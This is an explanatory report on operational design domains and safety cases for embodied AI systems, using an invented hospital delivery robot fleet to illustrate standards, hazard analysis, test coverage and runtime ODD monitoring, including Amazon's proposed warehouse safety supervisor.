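# Operational design domains and safety cases for embodied AI systems

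## What an operational design domain and a safety case are

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a developer has designed an automated system to operate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The term ODD comes from road vehicle automation, while safety cases are older and come from hazardous industries, beginning with nuclear power. Both now matter for embodied AI systems, which are machines whose learned software senses and acts in the physical world.

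Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI in Action*, count driverless cars, warehouse robots, inspection drones and assistive robots in healthcare as embodied AI. Their paper summarises a panel at an engineering congress, so it offers expert opinion and no measurements. They demand more assurance from these machines than from other software because an error can do physical damage at once, and that reason is hard to dispute even without measurements.

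Most of the public evidence about such systems comes from road vehicles, and much of the vocabulary assumes a road. In an invented example off the road, a hospital runs 100 wheeled delivery robots, each with one arm. They carry medicines, blood samples and linen between wards, and use the arm to press lift buttons and open cupboards. Each robot works 2,000 hours a year, so the fleet works 200,000.

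### The conditions and the task

Most later definitions of the ODD repeat the one in *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary of driving automation from the engineering standards body SAE International. *J3016* defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a single feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road characteristics. One of SAE's examples is an automated truck that collects parts in a geo-fenced seaport and takes them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only and on one prescribed route. All the conditions must hold at the same time, so the same truck on the same route after dark is outside its ODD.

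An ODD records the conditions that the developer intends the machine to handle, but it is not evidence that the machine can handle them. A company may also set the boundary for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, and not only because of the technology's limits. An ODD for the hospital robots might specify the corridors and lifts of three named buildings, dry and level floors, walking pace, ordinary indoor lighting, and no fire alarm sounding. Standards bodies have published structured schemes for writing ODDs, including ISO's *Road Vehicles*, which ISO offers to organisations that develop safety cases.

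Inside its ODD, a vehicle performs what SAE calls the dynamic driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination or departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task.

Some of SAE's vocabulary applies easily to the hospital robot. The robot's moment-to-moment task includes steering round a bed but not deciding which ward gets its antibiotics first. SAE wrote the vocabulary for motor vehicles on roads, though, so it has no terms for an arm reaching, gripping or handing something over. The robot's developer would have to write out that part of the task before stating the conditions in which the robot can do it.

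A failure in the system can interrupt the task, and so can an ODD exit, which occurs when the actual conditions stop meeting the ODD. The response to either is called the fallback. It usually aims for a minimal risk condition, which SAE describes as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. For example, a driverless vehicle in a city centre might turn on its hazard lights, pull over to the shoulder, park and call for help.

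BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines the term slightly more broadly, with the stop reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss". Including "other loss" is useful for robots, because a delivery robot that has stopped will not run into anybody but may be blocking a fire door or have an urgent blood sample in its drawer.

### Why a level says little by itself

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At levels 3 and 4, the ADS performs the whole driving task within its ODD. The fallback at level 3 is a person, who must be ready to take over when the system issues a takeover request or when something in the vehicle has evidently broken, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without help.

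A feature's level does not indicate how hard its operating conditions are. Driverless airport shuttles have met the definition of level 4 for decades, on fixed courses where barriers keep everything else out. A level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces a much harder technical problem. This is why SAE International holds that an accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 needs both the level and the ODD. The levels describe who does what and do not rank features by merit or sophistication. The manufacturer assigns the level from its own knowledge of the design, and no set of tests can settle it conclusively. If a salesman tells the hospital that a robot is "level 4", the hospital learns that the developer intends the robot to work without relying on a person to step in, but not under which conditions.

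Even the line between levels 3 and 4 is less firm than it looks, because the term "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. SAE allows the condition's form to vary with the failure and the circumstances, and a stop in the current travel path can qualify. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, a system that can only stop in its lane will always reach it. That system would be level 4 by definition, and level 3 would disappear, although a car that stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond has long been the textbook example of level 3.

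Smith's remedy is to separate the state that a system can attain from the state that one should expect. The expected state depends on the rest of the vehicle and on the surroundings, but not on the ADS's shortcomings. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be the best that any driver could do, so the expected and attainable states are the same. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car could still physically reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane counts as a failure of the ADS even if the ADS can do no better.

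He concedes that the proposal requires separating the ADS from the rest of the vehicle, which is hard when one company designs everything as a unit. A hospital robot would probably be designed that way. The underlying idea still applies, because the hospital can say in advance where a stopped robot is tolerable and hold the developer to that regardless of the robot's capabilities. The vocabulary may also change, since ISO lists the international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

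### The safety case

Neither an ODD nor an automation level shows that a machine is safe. SAE states explicitly that its vocabulary imposes no requirements and provides no basis for judging performance. The developer has to argue that the machine is safe in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition that requires this argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid, to rest on a body of evidence, and to show that the system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom.

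The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases after a 1957 fire in one of the plutonium production piles at Windscale. The fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* in Nuclear Engineering International. Feakins et al. date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, and *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, also traces the concept to the Act of that year.

 

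The starting date of 1965 is partly a convention, because the licensing of nuclear sites was already some years old when UK Parliament's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* (1965) consolidated Acts of 1959 and 1965. Under the Act only a corporate body could hold a site licence, and the holder could not transfer it.

A second British law broadened the appeal of safety cases. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 replaced a patchwork of detailed rules with broad goals, on the principle that those who create a risk are best placed to manage it. The Act does not require a safety case, as Risktec points out, but operators who can no longer just show that they followed detailed rules have to explain why their own measures are enough, which is what a safety case does. Safety cases have since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings, vehicles that rely on machine learning, and AI systems more generally.

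A safety case can also be badly done. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" when the document only rubber-stamps a decision already made. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) used the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod to remind nuclear engineers of the stakes. The aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in 2006 when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

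Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should grow out of risk management that runs from design until the system goes out of service. They think developers of large general-purpose AI models too often argue that a system is safe because it didn't behave badly in tests. An aircraft engine, they say, is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. The same criticism applies equally to a robot maker whose only argument for safety is a three-month trial without incidents.

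### Why each depends on the other

By definition, a safety case applies to a specified operating context, which the ODD describes. "The robot can carry medicines along these corridors, at this speed, among these people, without an unacceptable risk of injury" is a claim that evidence can support or undermine, whereas "the robot is safe" is too vague to test. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer who has defined a vehicle's operating conditions must demonstrate that it operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or through a minimal risk condition.

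If the developer cannot show that the system is safe enough within the conditions, York advises considering restricting them further. The ODD determines what the safety case has to prove, but a gap in the proof can also lead the developer to narrow the ODD. For example, if the hospital developer has good evidence from dry vinyl floors and none from wet ones, it can gather the missing evidence or exclude wet floors.

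Excluding wet floors from the ODD creates a new claim to prove, namely that the robot can detect a wet floor. The US Department of Transportation likewise expects an automated driving system to identify whether it is inside its ODD. Some restrictions fail because the robot cannot detect the condition they depend on. For example, "No patients at high risk of falling" is a sensible restriction, but a robot cannot see a falls assessment. Either the staff enforce the restriction, in which case the safety case depends on them, or the developer replaces it with something the robot can detect, such as the boundary of a ward. The building may also not fit the ODD, however carefully the developer words it. If the cleaners mop every corridor at five in the morning, the hospital's real conditions (its target operational domain) include wet floors.

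### Hazards, faults and insufficiencies

The evidence in a safety case concerns hazards. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a heavy robot moving through a corridor where frail people walk. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines severity with likelihood, so a robot that scrapes a door frame every week may pose less risk than one that knocks a patient over once in several years.

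Exposure is the amount of operation over which somebody counts events, in miles, hours or tasks. An injury every 200,000 hours sounds rare, but at that rate the hospital fleet would injure about one person a year. (Engineers who work with ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard discussed next, use "exposure" differently, for how likely a vehicle is to be in a situation where a given malfunction would be dangerous.)

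Harm can arise in two different ways, and the car industry has a standard for each. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. For example, a wheel-speed sensor might fail and read zero while a robot is rolling down a ramp, causing the controller to add power and the robot to run into a visitor. The classic defence is redundancy, which here means fitting a second sensor and stopping the robot when the two readings disagree.

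ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers cases where every part works as built but the system still handles a situation badly. For example, a patient may be sitting in a corridor with an infusion line running to a pole a metre away. The robot's software detects the patient and the pole but not the line, finds the gap wide enough to pass, and drives the robot through the line. Engineers call the weakness behind such an event a functional insufficiency. A second sensor of the same type would have missed the line too, so the developer needs different sensors, better training data, a rule against passing between a person and a pole, or a narrower ODD.

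The two standards cover road vehicles, so they don't apply to a hospital robot. The distinction still applies readily to robots, and it is arguably more important for those that work within arm's reach of people.

It also shows a limit of the fallback. Only a system failure or an ODD exit triggers the fallback. Nothing has malfunctioned and the corridor lies within the ODD, so the infusion line doesn't trigger a stop. The developer could add "no infusion lines across the path" to the ODD, which would make the accident an ODD exit. But York's second demand would then require the robot to detect the line that it failed to see.

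This kind of harm is especially hard to rule out with learned software. Li and colleagues report from their panel that a model may do well in testing and still fail in a rare situation, and that nobody can list every situation in advance.

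## How the permitted operating conditions are written down

An ODD lists conditions rather than individual situations, which keeps it manageably short. A limit such as "floors sloping by no more than 2%" covers many situations, and a tester can check it with a spirit level. The developer works out these limits by starting from the place where the machine will work.

### From the building to the boundary

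ISO 34503, ISO's standard for writing the ODDs of automated driving systems, distinguishes the ODD, which specifies a machine, from the target operational domain, which describes a place (ISO, 2023). A hospital that buys robots from several makers has one target operational domain, but each make of robot has its own ODD. The standard calls the conditions around the machine at a given moment the current operational domain.

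ISO is less clear about whether the ODD or the target operational domain should be larger. Within a few paragraphs, it says that the target domain is often larger, that the ODD is expected to cover all of the target domain, and that either can be larger. The first statement probably describes how deployments turn out, and the second what a buyer should ask for. Where the target domain includes conditions outside the ODD, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk.

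The robot's ODD and the conditions in the hospital would more likely overlap only partly. The robot may be able to handle ramps, which the hospital doesn't have, but it can't handle the hospital's wet floors. If 2% of the fleet's 200,000 hours a year were on wet floors, the robots would spend 4,000 hours a year outside their ODD. To avoid this, the hospital could reschedule cleaning or keep the robots parked while the floors are wet.

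The developer surveys the building, at five in the morning as well as at eleven, and lists every attribute that could affect the robot. Each attribute then needs a limit that two people could check with instruments and agree on whether it is met. "Walking pace" becomes a maximum speed of 1.0 metre per second, and "ordinary indoor lighting" becomes 50 to 1,000 lux at floor level.

The developer next has to write out the exclusions, because readers could take an unmentioned condition as either permitted or excluded. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) requires anyone who chooses a broad attribute to comply with everything under it, including the parts that the ODD doesn't mention. Under that rule, a developer who writes "doors" has committed to handling glass doors, fire doors and automatic doors. BSI withdrew the document in March 2025,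 after ISO 34503 had incorporated much of it, but the rule is still a good way to read an ODD.

Finally, the developer records the dependencies between attributes. In BSI's example, a system may drive at up to 70 mph when there is no rain and up to 40 mph when there is. Without that conditional statement, the developer would have to exclude rain from the ODD or limit the vehicle to 40 mph in all weather. However, each dependency makes the ODD's boundary harder to test.

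### A taxonomy made for roads

ISO 34503 sorts attributes under three headings. Scenery covers everything that stays in place, including zones, the drivable area and its surface, junctions and temporary structures. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery because they change state but stay in place. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the vehicle itself.

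A first draft of the hospital robot's ODD could use the same headings. All the numbers are invented, and a real developer would take them from tests.

| Heading | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped corridors, doors and lifts in buildings A, B and C; clear width of at least 1.5 m; slope of at most 2% | Stairs; kitchens; operating theatres; building works |
| Environmental conditions | 50 to 1,000 lux at floor level; 15 to 30°C | Wet floors; smoke; a sounding fire alarm |
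| Dynamic elements | People, beds, trolleys and wheelchairs; at most six people within 3 m; robot speed of at most 1.0 m/s | Ride-on floor cleaners; other makers' robots |
| Dependencies | At most 0.5 m/s with more than two people within 3 m | Lift journeys without a wireless connection |

A developer can also store such a table in a machine-readable format. The standards body ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD format in April 2025, with modular rules for including and excluding conditions. The format can describe target and current domains in the same way as ODDs, which should make it easier to compare what a robot can handle with what a building contains. OpenODD standardizes only how the limits are written, so a description can follow the format and still contain badly chosen limits.

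York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is better at exposing bad choices of operating conditions. It uses the broader term "operational domain model" for the scope within which a developer can demonstrate that a system is acceptably safe. This is more demanding than SAE's ODD, which records only what the developer designed for. To build the model, the developer defines what the system does by itself, then the domain in which it does it, then the scenarios that can arise there, and revisits earlier steps whenever a later one turns up something new. In one of York's examples, an office delivery robot relies on a person to load and unload its packages, so its domain need not cover shelves or grasping.

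The argument has to show that the model includes every element that could affect safety and describes each in enough detail. The draft above lacks detail in at least two places. It permits "doors", but York points out that some sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can't detect a translucent door, so the model should specify what doors are made of. It also permits "people", whereas York's example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area lists children and adults separately because the differences between them affect safety. The draft needs the same distinction, because children visit hospitals and the robot could meet them in the corridors even if it were kept off the children's ward.

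Each added distinction multiplies the number of combinations. For example, dividing doors into four materials and people into three age groups turns one combination of "door" and "person" into 12. York asks the developer to validate the model and revisit its level of detail as work on the scenarios and the design shows what matters. This is sensible, but York gives no formula for where to stop, which leaves a lot to the engineers' judgement.

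### What a robot's ODD has to add

Even with doors better described and children listed separately, the draft covers only a small vehicle driving indoors and leaves out the arm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots dependable, lists what a robot's boundary should specify, including tools, payloads, object classes, kinds of physical contact, closeness to people, types of task and supervision. Labels such as "indoor operation" are too broad because they leave out variables that directly change the risk. Tests with one gripper or payload don't establish that the robot is safe with another.

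The ISO standard has an annex on conditions inside the vehicle, where a robot maker could describe the gripper and payload, but the maker would still need somewhere to describe the work. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* applies the ODD to mobile robots and suggests that one possible condition is having no people in the work area. That would suit a fenced warehouse, but a hospital robot could rarely move under it because people are usually nearby. Its ODD has to state how near people may be and what the robot may do at that distance.

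| Addition | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Delivery between listed stations; pressing lift buttons; opening two listed types of cupboard | Handing anything to a patient |
| Objects | Sealed containers of up to 5 kg; bagged linen of up to 8 kg | Open liquids; loose needles and blades |
| Instructions | Station and item chosen from a menu by logged-in staff | Free speech; requests from patients |
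| People nearby | Arm movement with nobody within 1 m | Deliberate contact with a person |
| Equipment | The gripper and controller used in the tests | Any other gripper or controller |

The additions also change the entries that the robot's ODD shares with a car's. A corridor 1.5 metres wide may be wide enough for the base to drive through but too narrow for the arm to open a cupboard while a bed goes by. The developer therefore has to state limits for each task, so the robot has separate ODDs for driving, pressing lift buttons and opening cupboards.

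Another gap is that an ODD does not define behaviour. WMG, a University of Warwick department that works on vehicle safety, makes this point about road traffic in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to drafters of UN vehicle rules. An ODD can list pedestrians without recording whether they wait at the kerb. Likewise, six people within three metres satisfy the hospital's limit whether they are sitting in a waiting area or running to an emergency. The developer has to cover the difference in the test scenarios.

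### When the instructions are open-ended

The table restricts staff to a menu, which avoids the problem of interpreting free-form language. That is probably the right choice for a first release, but much of the appeal of robots that run on language models is that people can tell them what to do in their own words. In conventional hazard analysis, analysts take a robot's functions one at a time and work out how each could cause harm. If a nurse can ask for anything, they have no finite list of functions to work through.

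*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by breaking instructions into physical properties. Experts first write a rule base that links people, objects and activities to properties that matter for risk. For a child, these include sudden sideways movement and unpredictability, and for a delivery, the stability of the load. The software picks out the key words in an instruction, matches them by meaning to entries in the rule base, and passes the linked properties to a large language model. The model must then describe how up to three factors could combine to cause harm.

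In their main example, a robot delivers hot soup while a child is playing. The child darts in front of the robot, which makes an emergency stop to avoid a collision, and the soup spills and scalds the child. A hazard analysis that looked at collisions and spills separately could easily miss this, because the emergency stop that prevents the collision causes the spill.

In a later stage, the model turns the hazard into a requirement, using the robot's physical limits and relevant clauses from safety standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. In the soup example, it produces a rule that caps how hard the robot may brake when it is carrying something hot and might hit somebody.

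That rule is useful but incomplete, because gentler braking increases the stopping distance. Ignoring reaction time, a robot that brakes from speed v at a steady rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 1.0 m/s, it needs 0.25 metres if it brakes at 2 m/s², but 1 metre if it brakes at 0.5 m/s². To stop within 0.25 metres at the gentler rate, it must travel at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the hospital wants soup delivered, the ODD therefore needs a new dependency between load and speed, much like BSI's between rain and speed.

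Chen and colleagues tested ARGOS on 48 starting scenarios, which it expanded into 365 hazard scenarios. A separate language model scored the results. For uncovering rare or hidden hazards, ARGOS averaged 8.21 out of 10, against 6.73 for the same language model with no added properties and 6.57 when that model was prompted to reason through the physics in steps. Three human reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced each one. They also ranked ARGOS first, with 7.26 against 6.43 and 5.29. The automated scores were about 1.5 points higher than the human ones, and they did not penalise the step-by-step method for repeatedly describing the same slip-and-fall accident.

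The evidence for the requirements is weaker. Only the language model scored them, and it gave the full system 7.97 and the plain model 7.38. The difference is less than half the standard deviation of either set of scores. All these tests evaluate text, and Chen and colleagues report no trial in which a robot followed the requirements.

More fundamentally, the scores don't measure how many hazards the method missed. Measuring that would take an independent list of hazards, perhaps from accident records, to compare with the output. The output depends heavily on the rule base. In another example, the robot carries a rose near a balloon. ARGOS limits the arm's force, while the plain model limits only its speed, because the rule base has an entry for thorns. Without an entry for infusion lines, ARGOS might well overlook the patient tethered to a pole. The instructions may be unlimited, but experts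 still wrote the list of properties, and Chen and colleagues present the system as an assistant to experts, not a replacement.

### From conditions to a test plan

An ODD specifies conditions, but a test also needs events. Under ISO's procedure, testers analyse the ODD to generate scenarios and then choose behaviours to test from a library. For the hospital robot, a tester might pick a corridor 1.6 metres wide, lit at 60 lux, with a bed parked on the left. This static scene becomes a scenario when the tester adds that a nurse steps backwards out of a doorway once the robot is two metres away, and that the robot should stop without touching her.

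Testers also use the ODD to sort tests into those inside its boundary, those on it and those outside. They need all three, since a robot permitted only on dry floors should work well there and refuse to set off across a wet one. ISO requires a comparison of the scenarios with the ODD to show how much of the test space the scenarios cover.

Full coverage is out of reach even for a short ODD. Six attributes (width, light, slope, load, speed and the number of people nearby) with five values each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, before events are included. A common way to reduce the number of tests is pairwise testing, in which every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. Six attributes form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so the tests need to cover only 15 × 25 = 375 pairs of values.

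Each run fixes all six attributes and so covers 15 pairs of values. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 25 runs, and for these numbers of attributes and values, a known mathematical design called an orthogonal array does it in exactly 25. The method is appealing because it needs far fewer runs than testing every full combination of values.

Pairwise testing takes fewer runs but can miss the soup accident, which requires a nearby child, an open container of hot liquid and a high speed. With only two of these conditions, nobody gets scalded, because a slow robot can stop gently, a sealed container doesn't spill, and without the child the robot has no reason to brake. The plan could test every pair of these conditions without ever combining all three. Six attributes with five values each give 2,500 combinations of three values, and the 25 runs cover only 500 of them.

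Pairwise coverage also depends on the attributes and values the developer chose. Tests at 50 and 200 lux may miss a fault at 120 lux, where the corridor lights begin to flicker. An attribute that nobody listed, such as the infusion line, contributes no pairs, so the plan can reach 100% coverage without testing it. Dependencies between attributes also put some of the 375 pairs, such as six people nearby at full speed, outside the ODD, and these belong in a different set of tests. Pairwise testing works best as a minimum, to which testers add three-way combinations drawn from the hazard analysis.

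### Judging the data by the ODD

With learned software, the developer must also check whether the training and test data cover the ODD. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) announces a method for this, called OASISS, which researchers at WMG created with the self-driving company Wayve. OASISS first checks that the data are complete, meaning that they cover both the ODD and the conditions the system is likely to meet in service (the target operational domain described above). For example, if a car isn't designed for snow but is intended for London, where it occasionally snows, OASISS would still check for snowy scenarios.

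The next check is representativeness, which means that conditions appear in the data about as often as they do where the system will be used. A car meant for a rainy region needs data that reflect how rain falls there over time. Where the data fall short, the developer can argue that the system is still safe to operate, which lets regulators see the gaps.

Making developers explain gaps is better than having them report only the size of a dataset. But Warwick overstates what the framework can do by claiming it will determine whether a self-driving system is safe enough for the real world. The framework examines data, and a system can still learn badly from good data. The announcement also gives no results from applying the framework to a working system, and one of the framework's two creators is a company whose products it could be used to judge.

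A dataset can score well on representativeness while omitting a rare condition. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats representativeness as a discrepancy between statistical distributions, which makes it precise but weights conditions by how common they are. Suppose children run through the hospital corridors in 200 of the fleet's 200,000 hours, or 0.1%. A dataset with no running children but everything else in proportion would differ from reality by only 0.1% in total variation distance, a standard measure. The completeness check should catch the omission if someone listed running children as a condition. A developer would also do well to collect far more data on running children than their true proportion would require, and accept a worse representativeness score.

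### Do measurable limits settle the matter?

These methods all rely on someone being able to tell whether a condition holds. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* argues that existing ODD definitions are often too ambiguous for anyone to confirm that a dataset contains the conditions they name. "Heavy rain" and "busy corridor" have no exact thresholds, and a corridor can go from quiet to busy in seconds.

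The usual solution is to replace the vague attribute with a measurable proxy, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour for "heavy rain" or the number of people within three metres for "busy". This works well for many attributes but takes care, because rain can be heavy at one end of a street and absent at the other. BSI's *Operational design domain*, a guide to ISO 34503, includes in its scope detailed examples of how to describe rain and wind across space and time.

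A precise limit may still allow unsafe conditions. A corridor can measure 400 lux, well within the hospital's range, while low sun on a polished floor blinds the robot's camera. The light meter is accurate, but it doesn't measure the glare that makes the robot fail.

Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people write ODDs around the conditions that people find difficult, such as fog and rain, whereas a learned component processes arrays of numbers and may fail under entirely different conditions. They give the example of an object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They argue that adding more detail to the human description does not make it match the component's actual domain, and may give false confidence. They prefer to probe the trained component to find where it works, and then design protections for the conditions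 where it doesn't.

Their position paper reports no measurements, and they admit that they don't know how feasible the probing would be. A modest version is certainly possible. Testers can dim the lights in steps, record where the robot starts to miss people, and set the limit well above that level. They can do the same for glare once somebody has identified it as a factor. This ties the limit to the robot's actual performance, which answers part of the criticism. But it finds failures only along the attributes that testers vary, so lighting tests would not have turned up the street art.

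Measurable proxies, such as light level in lux, make it possible to check whether a corridor is within the limit, but the limit itself still has to be based on tests of the particular robot. It can also go out of date while the ODD stays the same. For example, after a software update the robot may no longer detect a dark trouser leg at 60 lux, even though the ODD table still permits operation at 50 lux.

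## Detecting the edge of the domain and stopping safely

While it works, a robot has to check many times a second that it is still within the limits of its ODD. It measures the conditions around it, compares them with the limits, allowing a margin for error, and then continues, slows down, takes another route or stops. Reacting too late means the robot operates in conditions where nobody has shown it to be safe, while reacting too readily means robots often stop in the hospital when they don't need to.

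### From a reading to an action

The hospital robot's ODD requires at least 50 lux at floor level. If its light sensor can be wrong by 10 lux, a reading of 55 may mean a true level of 45, so the robot has to treat a reading of 60 as the limit. It should also wait for a higher reading, perhaps 70, before it resumes normal operation. Otherwise it would stop and start repeatedly in a corridor where the light hovers around 60.

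The margin has to cover the distance the robot travels before it stops, as well as measurement error. Suppose the robot needs 0.5 seconds to recognise a wet patch and begin braking. At 1.0 m/s it covers 0.5 metres in that time and another 0.25 metres while braking at 2 m/s², so it must recognise the patch from at least 0.75 metres away. If its camera can recognise wet vinyl only within 0.5 metres, the robot can still keep off it by travelling at 0.5 m/s, because it then stops in about 0.31 metres.

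Slowing down is often the best first response because it gives the robot more time to observe its surroundings and reduces the distance it needs to stop. Rerouting is better, but only if the problem is detected before the robot enters the corridor.

### Conditions that sensors measure and conditions that software infers

Some limits are easy to monitor because a sensor measures the condition directly. The robot can read its speed, tilt, air temperature, gripper load and wireless signal strength, and an engineer can check each reading against a reference instrument. But even a good sensor may detect a condition too late. A tilt sensor registers a 3% ramp only once the wheels are on it, so the robot needs a map to avoid the ramp.

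Software has to use camera images and laser returns to infer other conditions, such as whether the floor is wet, how many people are within three metres and whether one of them is a child. Its error rate varies with the scene. The monitor often relies on the same perception network that the robot uses to steer. If the network can't distinguish wet vinyl from polished vinyl, the robot will drive onto the wet patch while the monitor reports a dry floor. A separate sensor that measures how the floor reflects infrared light could still fail, but for different reasons.

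The robot can also get information from outside. The hospital's alarm panel can send it a signal, and the cleaners can mark a corridor as closed. For autonomous cars, new rules in California let emergency officials send a fleet operator an electronic request to clear or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This kind of boundary doesn't depend on what the car can see, but somebody has to send the message in time, since a car travelling at 30 mph covers a mile in two minutes.

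### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

None of these checks helps with a condition that nobody listed. Engineers therefore add a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. One common method uses an image's features, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image before labeling it. The developer records the features of the training images, and the detector measures how far each new image's features are from them. It raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold, set so that, say, 99% of ordinary images stay below it. Another method trains several networks separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

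Relying on the network's own confidence is simpler but riskier, because a network can be confidently wrong. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) includes this failure in a hazard analysis of a warehouse robot. In one scenario, the robot fails to stop for workers because their yellow vests don't match the training data, even though no component has broken. Negri, who leads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, presented the analysis at an MIT workshop.

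In another of Negri's scenarios, the colour of the warehouse lighting shifts and the perception system's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, which means its error rate more than quadruples. These figures illustrate the hazard analysis, and Negri reports no experiment behind them. A detector that judges one image at a time could easily miss such a slow change, because each day's images look almost the same as the previous day's. Detecting it requires a comparison over a longer period, such as between this week's average distance from the training data and the first week's.

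The detector responds to unfamiliar scenes, whether or not they are dangerous. It may trigger every December on harmless Christmas decorations in a ward, yet miss the hazard of the infusion line because patients and poles are common in the network's training data.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if ODD exits are rare. Suppose the hospital fleet makes five trips per robot-hour, or one million trips a year, and one trip in 1,000 leaves the ODD. Suppose also that the monitor detects 99% of these exits and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips. Each year it would detect 990 exits and raise 9,990 false alarms.

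| | Trips | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that leave the ODD | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Trips that stay inside | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,980 | 989,020 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms (about 9%) are correct. The hospital would see about 27 false alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.1% of trips.

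Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per trip is hard to achieve. At five trips an hour, a trip lasts 12 minutes, and a monitor that checks ten times a second makes 7,200 checks per trip. If errors on different checks were independent, meeting that rate would require no more than about 1.4 false alarms per million checks. Real errors tend to cluster, because a strange reflection can trigger false alarms for several seconds, so the developer should measure false alarms over whole trips.

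Even an alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven raises the probability that the robot is outside its ODD from 0.1% to 9%, which easily justifies slowing down for a few seconds. That increase is a much weaker reason to stop in front of a lift, and staff who see 27 pointless stops a day may start overriding the monitor.

A second monitor could reduce unjustified stops. If the robot stops only when both monitors raise an alarm, and their errors are independent, about 91% of stops are justified. However, the pair misses almost 2% of exits, twice as many as one monitor. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since low sun on a polished floor could blind two cameras at once. A developer might reasonably let one alarm slow the robot down and require both for a full stop, provided that slowing down keeps people safe in the meantime.

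### Amazon's proposed supervisor

Amazon is developing a design along these lines for its warehouse robots. The baseline robot in Negri's analysis can respond to a nearby person only by carrying on or making an emergency stop. The proposed Runtime Safety Supervisor sits between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. One part looks for unfamiliar inputs, gradual drift, delays and failing sensors, and another runs a virtual model of the robot to estimate risk a little way ahead. A third can then change the robot's operating mode, slow it down or stop it.

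The ODD for this robot covers an indoor warehouse lit at 1,000 to 10,000 lux, speeds up to 2.0 m/s and at most 40 robots per zone. The robot must travel no faster than 1.0 m/s within two metres of a person, and no faster than 0.5 m/s within one metre. When the monitor detects an unfamiliar input or a degraded sensor, the supervisor has two seconds to reduce the speed to 0.5 m/s. A robot moving at full speed could travel almost four metres in that time, so this slowdown can't replace the separate requirement to issue a stop command within about 100 milliseconds of detecting someone inside the braking distance.

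The supervisor also handles lost messages. In one scenario, radio interference blocks an emergency-stop command and the robot keeps operating. Under the new design, the robot must acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and if no acknowledgement arrives, the supervisor resends the command up to three times.

Some of the acceptance criteria are modest. The perception system must detect 98% of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios, which allows 1,000 misses. At least 95% of safety interventions must succeed, and fewer than 2% are allowed to create a new hazard. If the hospital robots intervened on each of their 10,980 alarms a year, a 2% rate would mean about 220 new hazards, most of them from false alarms.

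The analysis also gives reason to doubt the ODD's limit of 40 robots per zone. One of the scenarios describes a system designed for 20 robots, where processing time rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds with 50 robots. If 20 is the real design figure, a zone with 30 robots would pass every ODD check but could still be too slow to stop for a person.

Negri counts all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but only in the sense that the design has a component or a baseline function for each. The supervisor is still in development. In March 2026 the analysis, design and simulation were under way, and Amazon had yet to schedule either the 30-day pilot with 10 robots or the six-month trial with 120.

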